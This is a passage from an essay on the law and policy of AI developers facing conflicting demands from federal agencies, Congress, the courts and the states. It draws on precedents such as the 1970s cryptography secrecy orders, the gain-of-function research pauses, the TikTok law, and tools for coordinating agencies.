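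These orders were binding, and the inventors had to keep quiet about their devices, but they could still complain about the orders, and did. Davida's chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew his order within about two months. Nicolai's lasted until the autumn. Although the law was never in much doubt, officials withdrew the orders because they were embarrassing and, in Davida's case, hard to justify for work that a university had done in the open with public money.

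That money came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research in American universities. NSA officials had visited the foundation in 1977 and suggested that the law gave their agency control over cryptography grants. The foundation's lawyers found no such law, and the foundation agreed only to let the NSA comment on proposals as one reviewer among others.

The disagreement returned in 1980, when Adleman applied to the NSF for a grant and learned that the NSA wanted to fund part of the work instead. He refused the NSA's money because he feared it would give the agency control over publication. After a public argument that reached the White House, the NSF continued to fund cryptography and the NSA began offering its own grants. A researcher who distrusted one office could still apply to the other. In the terms of the three-office example, the NSA needed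 the NSF's agreement to cut off a researcher's funds and did not get it.

Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, turned to persuasion. He met researchers, spoke publicly about the agency's concerns and argued for a law requiring review before publication. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group, and in February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review instead of a law. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, the agency could ask for changes and explain them, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a small advisory committee or publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary review was unnecessary.

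Some authors sent their papers in and others never did. The system probably did little harm to science, and it gave the NSA early notice of what cooperative researchers had found, but it could not stop a determined author from publishing.

### The pause on virus experiments, 2014 to 2017

Virologists complied much more fully with officials' requests, mostly because of money. "Gain-of-function" research changes an organism to give it a new ability. The disputed experiments made dangerous viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease, to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In 2011 two teams reported making the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible among ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

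Scientists themselves started the first pause in January 2012, when 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. It lasted a year. The pause was voluntary and had no penalty for breaking it, but it covered a small field in which everyone knew who was doing the experiments.

Then in 2014 federal laboratories had several accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. On October 17 the White House science office and the Department of Health and Human Services announced a pause on federal funding for projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily transmitted between them through the air. SARS and MERS are respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.

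The same announcement bound some laboratories and only invited others:

| Laboratory's funding | Effect of the 2014 pause |
| --- | --- |
| Seeking new federal money | No money for covered experiments |
| Already holding a federal grant | A request to stop voluntarily |
| Private or foreign money only | A request to stop voluntarily |

For the middle group, the request was less voluntary than it seemed. Grants normally pay out year by year, and the official making the request worked for the agency that would decide on the next payment. A laboratory that ignored the letter might finish its current experiments and then lose the funding to continue. Parrillo's interviewees described the same pressure on companies that need an agency's approval.

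The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, counted 21 projects that the pause affected. Over the next three years it let 10 proceed, five on flu and five on MERS, which left 11 under the pause. MERS researchers had a good case for an exemption because the virus did not naturally make ordinary mice ill, so they needed to adapt it before they could test vaccines and drugs in mice. The policy also allowed exceptions for work that the head of the funding agency judged urgently necessary for public health or national security.

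The NIH therefore decided how the pause applied to each laboratory. In 2016 it asked about a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organisation that worked with a laboratory in Wuhan, and concluded that the planned coronavirus experiments fell outside the pause. It added a condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, there was a bitter political argument over whether the NIH had read the policy sensibly. At the time, a single office applied the definition, so laboratories did not have to guess which office's reading to follow.

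The review took more than three years, though officials had expected it to take about one. A federal advisory board debated the risks, consultants produced a long assessment of risks and benefits, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. The government had promised to end the pause once it finished a policy. The NIH lifted it on December 19, 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. A company facing the same terms would have been out of its market for three years.

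President Trump's executive order of May 5, 2025 halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. Its definition covered far more than the three viruses of 2014. The order also ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer.

The penalties also grew. A violation can cost a researcher current funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life-science grants. The government can also hold the institution responsible, so a university now has to consider how one laboratory's risk-taking could affect all its biology departments. Laboratories that take no federal money were still largely outside the government's reach. The order directed officials to devise a strategy for limiting and tracking research done without federal money, and to identify where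 they would need new legislation.

### Grants and revenue

The offices that were worried about the research did not always control what the researchers needed.

| | Cryptography, 1977–81 | Viruses, 2014–17 | Cryptography, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who asked | An NSA employee, then the NSA | White House science office and health department | NSA |
| Power | Export rules and secrecy orders, both run by other offices | Federal grants | None known |
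| Other offices | Justice and the NSF resisted | The main funder carried it out | No public support for a pause |
| Who stopped | A few inventors and one mailing, for months | 11 of 21 projects | Reportedly most OpenAI staff; neither company entirely |

Research continued in some form in all three cases, and each dispute shifted from whether to do the work to who should see it first. The cryptographers got voluntary review, the virologists got review before funding, and OpenAI and Anthropic describe "close consultation" with the government on what to disclose and when. Researchers seem more willing to give up secrecy or speed than to drop a subject, but this is based on only three cases, and in the third the companies are the main source for what they did.

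An AI company doesn't depend on government money the way a grant-funded laboratory does. When the NIH withheld a grant, it both punished a virologist for continuing and took away the money for the experiment, so the penalty largely enforced the pause. If the government cancels Anthropic's contract, the company can still run all its chips. To get the same effect, officials would have to control something the company can't replace from its own income, such as its supply of chips.

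A Commerce directive like the one in June, applied to foreign employees who work on cryptography, might have given the NSA some leverage, but nobody has reported that the NSA asked for one.

In other ways, a company is easier to restrain. Academic cryptographers built their careers on publishing, so any review threatened what they valued most. AI developers already keep their best methods secret from competitors, and they lose little more than some prestige by withholding a dangerous result. They are also hierarchies, and one message from Chen reportedly changed what a whole company's researchers were allowed to ask its models. The NSA could never have reached every mathematician interested in codes in 1977.

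The closest older parallel is from 1989, when Xerox asked the NSA to look at a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. The agency asked the company not to publish, and Xerox agreed, although it had paid for the work itself. But the paper had already gone to outside reviewers, and one of them passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil-liberties campaigner, who posted it on the internet.

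## What happens when Congress, the courts or the states pull against the executive?

The Commerce Department, the NSA and most other federal agencies answer to the president, who can settle a dispute between them by ordering one to yield. Nobody has that power when the president disagrees with Congress, or when a state sues a company that the administration would rather leave alone. A court can decide who is right, but only after someone with a legal stake brings a case, and the process may take years.

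Each side can also undermine the other's promises. A president can decline to collect a penalty that Congress wrote into law, and the next president can collect it. A state attorney general can sue over a product that federal testers approved. In the compliance formula, a deal with one of them may do little to lower p_c, the chance of punishment after complying, because the others never agreed to it.

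### The TikTok law

In January 2025 Congress and the president gave American companies opposite instructions about TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Officials feared that China's government could use the app to collect data on Americans. Trump had tried to restrict it by executive order in 2020, but federal courts found that this exceeded the president's emergency powers. In April 2024 Congress passed a statute instead.

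The new law applied to app stores and internet hosting companies, which had no dispute with the government. From January 19, 2025, they could not distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance had sold it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the attorney general could seek up to $5,000 from a violator for every American user who reached the app as a result. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the fines could in theory total $850 billion.

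The president could postpone the TikTok ban once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that there was a path to a sale, significant progress towards it and binding agreements to complete it. The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. It accepted that a ban would burden users' speech but found that keeping their data from China justified that burden.

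| 2025 | Officials | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 18–19 | The ban took effect; Trump, about to take office, promised to protect companies from liability | TikTok went offline and returned within a day; Apple and Google removed it from their stores |
| January 20 | Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days | Apple and Google kept it out |
| January 30 | The Justice Department sent letters of assurance | Apple and Google wrote back on February 8 and 10 |
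| February 11 | Attorney General Pam Bondi gave up any claims against both companies | Both restored the app on February 13 |
| April 4–5 | Trump added 75 days, and Bondi sent new letters | The app stayed in both stores |

Trump's January order did not use the 90-day extension and included none of the certifications. With later orders, the pause lasted about a year.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh had predicted the app stores' caution. At the January 10 hearing, he suggested that companies would not take the risk unless they could fully rely on a president's promise not to enforce the law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript US Supreme Court Oral Argument on TikTok*. Elizabeth Prelogar, the government's lawyer, called that a "tricky question", though she thought companies would have a strong defence. She agreed with Justice Sonia Sotomayor that a violation would remain a violation whatever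 the new president did, and that the government would have five years to sue. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the next administration could still sue over a download from February 2025.

Bondi's letters promised companies much more than the January order did. In *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (Bondi, 2025), she named each company and the dates covered, and wrote that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims. Apple and Google restored TikTok two days later, according to press reports quoted in MuckRock's *Attorney General Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166*. TikTok needed hosting companies to come back on January 19, so some of them must have accepted a weaker promise under the same law.

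The department also gave some companies more protection than others. In the April letters, published as the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), Bondi waived claims against Apple and Google. She told Amazon and Microsoft that they had committed no violation, but she did not waive claims against them. Apple and Google may have received more protection because they had asked for it.

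Even the waiver may not last. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, argues that a future administration would probably not be bound by it. Bondi's letters rested on the theory that the law did not limit the president's power over foreign affairs, but the statute has no exception for that power. The journalist Charlie Savage contrasts the letters with President Obama's policy of not deporting certain immigrants. Officials described that policy as revocable and never claimed it made anyone's presence lawful. The Justice Department's web page *Foreign Adversary Apps* (2025), updated that September, still described distributing such apps as generally unlawful.

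### What companies could learn from TikTok

The potential fines were large enough to keep TikTok out of the two main app stores for almost four weeks, although the president had publicly promised not to enforce the law. Suppose carrying TikTok was worth $1 billion to a store and the store's maximum fine was $400 billion. The store would do better to keep the app out if it thought the chance of paying the full fine was more than 1 in 400.

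Apple and Google restored the app anyway. They presumably thought a later government was very unlikely to sue, or no judge would impose anything near the maximum after a letter like Bondi's. They may also have worried about angering a president who wanted the app back.

A company seeking an assurance should get a letter from the office that can sue it. The letter should name the company and the conduct, and give up the claim rather than postpone it. A speech or a general order is worth less, at least to a company with a lot to lose.

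The TikTok episode weakened the threat Congress can make in future laws. Only the attorney general could enforce the TikTok law, and Bondi wrote that the Justice Department would intervene in lawsuits to guard that exclusive authority. Developers will want to know who can enforce a future AI statute. If only the attorney general can, the president's opinion of the law may matter as much as its wording. Congress could also let states or private parties sue, as it does in antitrust law. That would make punishment more certain, but no single official could then promise a company that it would not be punished.

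The threat did eventually contribute to a sale. In January 2026 ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture, keeping just under 20%. It is hard to say how much the statute contributed, since Trump was also pressing for a deal and China had to allow it.

### Fair notice

Contradictory messages can also give a company a defence in court. The Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids punishment under a rule that does not give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it prohibits, or is so vague that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

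In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court applied this to the Federal Communications Commission. The commission had tolerated isolated swear words and brief nudity until 2004, when it adopted a stricter policy and then applied it to programmes that Fox and ABC had broadcast before the change. ABC and its affiliates faced about $1.24 million in fines for roughly seven seconds of nudity in a police drama. The justices set aside the findings against both networks because neither could have known about the new policy when it broadcast the programmes. Fox had not paid a fine, but the finding could have hurt its reputation and counted against it at licence renewal.

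This defence would help a developer punished for something it did before officials explained what they wanted. Take the company that stopped only pretraining because that was what Commerce meant by "pause training". If the government later fined it under the NSA's broader reading, it could cite Commerce's definition as evidence that its own reading was reasonable.

An appeals court accepted similar evidence in *General Electric v. EPA* (1995). It agreed with the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation of a rule on toxic waste but cancelled a $25,000 fine, partly because the agency's own divisions had disagreed about what the rule meant. The argument is weaker when two agencies disagree and only one of them administers the rule.

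The fair notice defence does not help a company resist a clear order about its future conduct. It would not have helped Anthropic resist the June directive, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick clearly stated what the company had to stop and was not punishing it for an earlier release. Officials can also remove the defence for later conduct by writing to the company to explain how they interpret the rule.

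### Relying on an official's word

A company has a different defence, called *entrapment by estoppel*, if an official told it that its conduct was legal. The company generally has to show that the official was responsible for the law and that it reasonably relied on the assurance.

The defence comes from two Supreme Court cases about individuals. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission investigating "un-American" activities told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. But Ohio law had taken that right away, and the state prosecuted them for refusing. The Court ruled that Ohio could not convict people for using a right its own officials had told them they had.

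In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the police chief of Baton Rouge let civil rights demonstrators gather across the street from a courthouse, about 100 feet from its steps. The state then convicted their leader, B. Elton Cox, under a law against demonstrating "near" a courthouse. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the word "near" was vague enough that the police had to interpret it on the spot, and the chief had in effect told Cox that the far side of the street was acceptable.

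Companies can use the defence too. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company charged with dumping waste in a river should have had a chance to show that the Army Corps of Engineers' regulations had misled it.

The value of an official's assurance to an AI developer depends heavily on who gives it. A letter from Commerce's export-control bureau stating that a release needs no licence would be strong evidence for the developer if the department later sought a penalty for that release. A friendly message from CAISI, which is also part of Commerce, would be weaker evidence because CAISI does not administer the export rules. An anonymous White House official's remark to a reporter would be weaker still.

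The app stores relied on the right official, since only Bondi could enforce the TikTok law. But they also knew the Supreme Court had just upheld it, so a later government could argue that no careful company would believe the attorney general could lift the ban. The law also imposed civil penalties, whereas Raley and Cox faced criminal convictions, and courts have applied the defence less consistently outside criminal law.

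Where the defence works, it lowers p_c, because a judge can hold the government to an official's promise even if that official no longer wants to keep it. But it protects only what the company has already done. If Anthropic could have proved that officials explicitly approved the release of Fable 5, it might have avoided a penalty for releasing the model, but Commerce could still have ordered it to stop offering it.

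### When an informal threat is illegal

The First Amendment limits jawboning. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission's scheme was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban books. The commission sent distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers visited afterwards to ask what the distributors had done, and one distributor stopped selling the listed books.

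The Supreme Court restated the test in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance in New York, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's that she would be less interested in their other violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the association's case continue. A plaintiff must show that the official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the target, any mention of consequences, and whether the target perceived a threat. An appeals court gave Vullo immunity from damages in 2025, so a valid complaint about jawboning does not guarantee compensation.

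*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided four weeks after *Vullo*, shows how hard such cases can be to bring. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts, many of them about Covid-19. The justices held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek an injunction because they had not shown a substantial risk that a particular official would soon cause a platform to restrict their speech. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before some of their contacts with officials.

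A developer that officials threaten directly would have an easier case than those users. It would know who called and what they threatened, and it could show that it acted because of the call. OpenAI would have had trouble showing this over GPT-5.6, since it was already cooperating and publicly defended the limited preview. Its customers would have had even more trouble, because they would first have had to prove that OpenAI would otherwise have given them access.

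The developer must also show that officials were suppressing speech. A threat to punish a company for publishing a paper on cryptography would clearly qualify. The NSA's request to pause that research is a harder case, because nobody has reported a threat behind it. An order to stop pretraining looks more like a limit on industrial activity. A company could argue that the finished model will produce speech, but courts have not settled that question. The First Amendment helped Anthropic in California because the judge found that officials had punished the company for its public statements.

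### Washington against the states

A state can make demands of a developer without federal approval, unless federal law overrides the state's law, which is called *preemption*. Congress can override state law explicitly, or a court can find that a company cannot obey both laws or that the state's law obstructs what Congress intended. Congress has not enacted general safety duties for frontier developers, so state safety rules have little federal law to conflict with.

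Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the December 2025 order directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge those laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force a month later. In the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), she complained of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

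None of this releases a developer from a state duty. Commerce must first refer a law, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must block the law, as Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains. Commerce was supposed to publish its list of onerous laws by March 11, 2026. It had not done so when the Justice Department entered its first case in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

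That case concerned a Colorado law requiring developers and users of AI to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", such as a hiring program that unfairly rejects members of one race. xAI sued on April 9, and the department joined the case on April 24. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that the department thought the law forced companies to discriminate. On May 14, before any ruling, Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but the state had already postponed the original law, and the governor had doubted it from the start.

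Other states have become more assertive. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) summarises their letter as asking for mandatory safety testing and incident reports, no federal preemption, and the power to enforce both federal and state rules.

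On October 14, attorneys general from eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, each in a court in their own state (Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes an "avalanche" of mail). They alleged that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, in breach of state laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. These consumer laws apply to every kind of business, so repealing a state's AI statute would not end such a case. The eight courts could also reach different conclusions about the same tests, and a settlement with one state would not bind the other seven.

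Private groups can also go to court. In November, Nagle (2026) reported in *Just the Docs* that four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to freeze frontier development. If a judge granted even part of this request, the developers would have to stop work that the president wants them to continue.

### Duties that conflict

A federal request can conflict with a developer's duty under state law. California requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering it. Suppose the incident involves a method of breaking encryption that the NSA has asked the company to keep within a small team. California lets companies remove national security details from the safety documents they publish, but the company would still have to report the incident to a state office. The NSA's request would not excuse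 the company from reporting, though a valid federal secrecy order might.

Cooperating with federal testing can increase a developer's risk of punishment by a state. A developer that gives CAISI an unreleased model may learn that the model has a dangerous weakness. If it releases the model anyway and advertises it as safe, a state could use the test results as evidence of deception. Because of this risk, lawyers may advise a company to test less or write less down.

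Some conflicts are less serious than companies claim. In December, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, gave the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they may collect or keep (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company could often check a document and then delete it. It would have less evidence if an official later asked for proof of the check, so meeting both requirements is awkward and expensive but not always impossible.

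Congress could settle much of this by statute, but it has not agreed on how. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House bill introduced a year later, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. In November 2026 one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Developers would then have a federal minimum but might still need to follow the strictest state on each point, and someone would have to decide which of two different audit rules was stricter.

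### Presidential control of the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission sided with the administration against the states on July 1, 2026, when its two remaining members voted to seek comments on a draft policy statement. Under the draft, federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The December order had directed the commission's chairman to issue a statement on this subject. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that the commission had no power to preempt state law.

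Two days before the vote, the Supreme Court had ruled that the president may fire the commissioners at will. Congress had let presidents remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the court had upheld that limit in 1935. Trump removed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without claiming any such cause, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to reject Slaughter's claim and overrule the 1935 decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority reasoned that the commission uses executive powers when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who use those powers. Sotomayor's dissent argued that the Constitution does not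 mention removal and that the majority was upsetting more than a century of practice.

The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but more than two dozen agencies have similar removal protections, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. The justices made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, upholding protections for its governors because of its distinct history.

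A developer that reaches a deal with the White House can now be more confident that the FTC will respect it, which lowers p_c. But the developer learns less than it used to from an FTC endorsement of a White House demand, since commissioners who disagree can lose their jobs. The arrangement may also be less durable. A new president once had to wait for commissioners' staggered seven-year terms to end, but can now replace the majority at once, subject to Senate approval of the new members, and abandon the old policy.

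The change is smaller in practice than in law. Lower courts had ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out while it considered the case. The president already controlled Commerce, the Pentagon and the NSA. Courts can still require the commission to have evidence and stay within its statutes. Congress can also limit the commission, for example by requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority vote before it acts, or by removing some of its powers.

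Congress will have more reason to try in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. Some of them want to keep their own committees' authority and are lobbying against a single select panel on AI, so developers could receive overlapping subpoenas.

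A developer may have to decide whether to give Congress documents that the White House wants kept private. If the developer refuses a subpoena, the House can vote to hold it in contempt and refer the matter for prosecution. The Justice Department, which declined to enforce the TikTok law, would decide whether to prosecute. The House could also sue for the documents itself, but the case might outlast the two-year Congress that wanted them.

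## How can agencies be made to speak together?

No higher authority settles disputes between Congress and the president, but the president can settle most disputes between federal agencies. Few agency disputes reach the president, however, and some do only after a company has received two incompatible letters. Governments therefore also use standing arrangements that make agencies consult each other, divide the work or decide together before anyone contacts the company.

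### Why Congress divides power, and why mergers rarely help

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) uses "shared regulatory space" to mean a field in which the law gives several agencies overlapping or interlocking powers. Food safety is a typical American case, involving fifteen federal agencies. The Food and Drug Administration regulates most foods, the Agriculture Department regulates meat and poultry, and the Environmental Protection Agency limits pesticide residues.

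Legislators sometimes divide power between agencies as a compromise. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president have to agree on emission rules for cars. An environmental agency acting alone would set stricter rules than all three could accept, and a transport agency acting alone would protect carmakers too much. If the two agencies share the job, they have to bargain, and the result may fall within the range the politicians wanted.

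Freeman and Rossi also list less noble reasons for overlap. Congressional committees want a role for the agencies they oversee, and their members can take credit for popular decisions and blame another committee's agency for the rest. Congress may want several kinds of expertise, or want to make it harder for an industry to win over its regulators. Some overlaps build up by accident as successive Congresses add new duties to old ones.

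Agencies' powers over AI developers seem to overlap by accident, since Congress wrote most of them for other purposes and never decided how Commerce, the Pentagon and the FTC should share responsibility. This is mildly encouraging, because Freeman and Rossi expect legislators to resist coordination less when the overlap wasn't designed to serve them.

Congress rarely agrees to the seemingly simpler solution of merging the agencies, since some committee would lose influence. A president can't do much of it alone. Mergers also tend to move disagreements inside the new agency without ending them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress put more than 40 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, yet disputes continued over which of them handled drug trafficking. Government auditors warned that the confusion could endanger officers.

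Federal agencies in the same department don't always act consistently toward AI developers. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos while the department was fighting the company in court. CAISI and the export-control bureau are both part of Commerce, but a developer whose model satisfies one can still receive an order from the other.

### Four tools and what they cost

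Freeman and Rossi sort the alternatives to merging into four groups. The mildest is consultation, which can be anything from a courtesy to a veto:

- A law may simply allow it. The EPA "may consult" other agencies before it registers a pesticide.
- A law may require it. Federal agencies must consult wildlife officials before doing anything that could threaten a protected species.
- The deciding agency may have to answer in public. For pesticide rules, the EPA must publish timely comments from the Agriculture and health departments, with its reply.
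- The other agency's advice may become the default. Energy regulators licensing a dam must follow wildlife agencies' recommendations unless they publish findings that doing so would conflict with the law.
- The deciding agency may need consent. The Interior Department can't issue rules on coal-mining waste until the EPA agrees.

Each stronger form gives the second agency more influence and takes more staff time. The deciding agency can easily treat the mild forms as a formality, especially when comments arrive after it has made up its mind. The strongest form lets one agency block all the others.

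Agencies can also sign a written agreement, usually called a memorandum of understanding. In 1954 the Food and Drug Administration and the FTC agreed that only one of them would bring a case against a company over its prescription drug advertising, unless the public interest required otherwise. An agreement like that gives a company some assurance that a case from one agency won't be followed by a second from the other.

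Agreements between agencies can be written quickly, but agencies can easily ignore them because courts generally don't enforce them. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed an agreement in 2006, but companies still had to apply to one agency after another. In 2009 the government negotiated a second agreement, with deadlines, a shared record and a new choice of lead agencies. Many agreements are also hard for outsiders to find.

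A joint rule is much firmer. Two or more agencies write one legal text, take public comments and adopt it together. Around 2009, American carmakers faced three sets of standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulated miles per gallon, the EPA was about to regulate grams of greenhouse gas per mile, and California had its own greenhouse gas standards. The two federal agencies could easily have used different cost models, credits and penalties. Instead they formed joint technical teams, whose members often met daily, and published a single programme in 2010. California agreed to treat compliance with the federal programme as compliance with its own rules, and the major carmakers promised not to sue.

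Writing a joint rule takes a lot of time and staff, and only 139 of the 3,572 federal rules in 2010 were joint. Once adopted, a joint rule lasts until the agencies repeat the whole procedure or Congress intervenes. It could settle whether "pause training" includes reinforcement learning, which a developer can't work out from separate letters from Commerce and the NSA. But it gives the agencies no new legal power, so if neither may order a pause, they can't order one jointly.

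The fourth tool is direction by the president, who can issue orders, appoint a coordinator or have a White House office circulate each agency's draft rules to the others. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can also settle legal disputes between agencies. Freeman and Rossi think central direction is necessary when agencies strongly disagree, since the other tools depend on agencies wanting to cooperate. But it uses up the president's attention and influence. A White House coordinator may also have no legal power and rely only on being close to the president, and the role can end when the president loses interest or leaves office.

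Freeman and Rossi rely on reasoning and examples, and do not measure whether coordination improved results. Freeman had worked in the Obama White House on several of the initiatives they describe. Their account of how each tool works is better supported than their optimism about the benefits.

In 2012 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, turned the study into recommendations. It advised agencies to write down how they will resolve disputes over jurisdiction, consult each other before they settle on positions, and publish agreements that affect the public. It also suggested expiry dates, so that someone has to check whether an agreement still works. The advice is modest, but many agencies had not done even this much. Auditors had found that seven of nine financial regulators had no written policy for coordinating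 their rules, although Congress had just ordered many of them to write rules together.

### Foreign investment: many agencies, one decision

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and eight other departments and White House offices vote, including Commerce, Defense, State, Justice and Homeland Security. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, assesses the threat but does not vote.

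Companies planning a deal that involves foreign investment file one notice with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, and it covers all the member agencies. Treasury then picks a lead agency that knows the industry, and the committee has 45 days for a first review. If a member still has concerns, the committee can investigate for another 45 days, and the lead agency may negotiate conditions, such as keeping foreign staff away from certain data. These conditions are binding, and the committee can fine a company that breaks them. If the members can't resolve their concerns, the case goes to the president, who alone can block the deal and has 15 days to decide.

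A cleared deal gets a *safe harbour*, which means the committee can't reopen it unless the companies gave false or incomplete information or seriously broke the conditions. Companies that never file get no such protection. For example, ByteDance bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 without clearance, and in 2020 Trump ordered it to sell the American business that had grown out of that purchase.

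This makes both the threat and the assurance strong. Any of the nine members can delay clearance over an unresolved concern, so a company can't ignore any of them, but clearance settles the matter with all nine. In the three-office example, the developer complied only when one settlement bound every office.

The process is slow and largely secret, and one stubborn agency can hold up a deal. It also leaves the hardest cases to politics. In December 2024 the committee could not agree on Nippon Steel's proposed purchase of U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked it in January 2025, and President Trump approved it with conditions that June.

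A similar committee for AI models would find it harder to promise a safe harbour, because a released model, unlike a steel mill, might become more dangerous when someone finds a new way to phrase a question. The committee would probably have to reserve the right to reopen a case when testers discover a serious new ability or jailbreak. It could still promise that all its members would act together if it reopened one. Congress would have to create the committee's powers, since CFIUS gets its own from a statute about investment.

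### Cyber incidents: a lead agency for each task

President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), issued in July 2016, tells agencies how to respond when hackers attack an American organisation. It keeps the agencies separate and gives each task a *lead agency*, the one that speaks and decides for the others on that matter:

| Task | Lead |
| --- | --- |
| Investigate and pursue the attackers | Justice Department, through the FBI |
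| Help the victim limit the damage and protect others at risk | Department of Homeland Security |
| Gather and share intelligence | Office of the Director of National Intelligence |

Whichever agency hears of an attack first has to tell the others, so a victim doesn't need to work out whom to call. For a significant incident, the lead agencies form a temporary group to run the response together. They did so in December 2020, after Russian hackers used SolarWinds software to enter government networks.

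This design mostly makes the government's message clearer. It doesn't strengthen the threat, because the directive created no new penalties. It also gives victims only limited assurance. Agencies are supposed to protect a victim's confidential details, but the directive didn't limit regulators' powers. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had no lead role in the response, sued SolarWinds for allegedly misleading investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025.

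Naming lead agencies is easy and needs no legislation. It works best when the agencies have compatible goals, as when they respond to a hack and all want the hackers out. But an office testing a model and an office trying to sell American AI abroad may disagree about whether the model should be on the market at all, and assigning responsibilities won't settle that disagreement.

### Penalties: the Justice Department's policy on piling on

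In May 2018 Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, announced a policy to discourage "piling on", in which several authorities punish a company for the same misconduct. Under the policy, Justice Department lawyers are to coordinate with one another when they set penalties, and to consider what the company is paying to other federal, state, local and foreign authorities. They may not use the threat of prosecution to extract a bigger civil settlement. They should also weigh how serious the misconduct was, what the law requires, whether coordination would cause delay, and how promptly the company came forward.

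Later that year the Brazilian oil company Petrobras agreed to pay $853 million over bribery. The Justice Department and the SEC each took 10%, and 80% went to Brazil.

The emphasis on coming forward matters. Suppose a developer finds that it misreported its training compute two years ago. Three authorities could each fine it 100, and it thinks there is a 0.4 chance that they will find out without being told.

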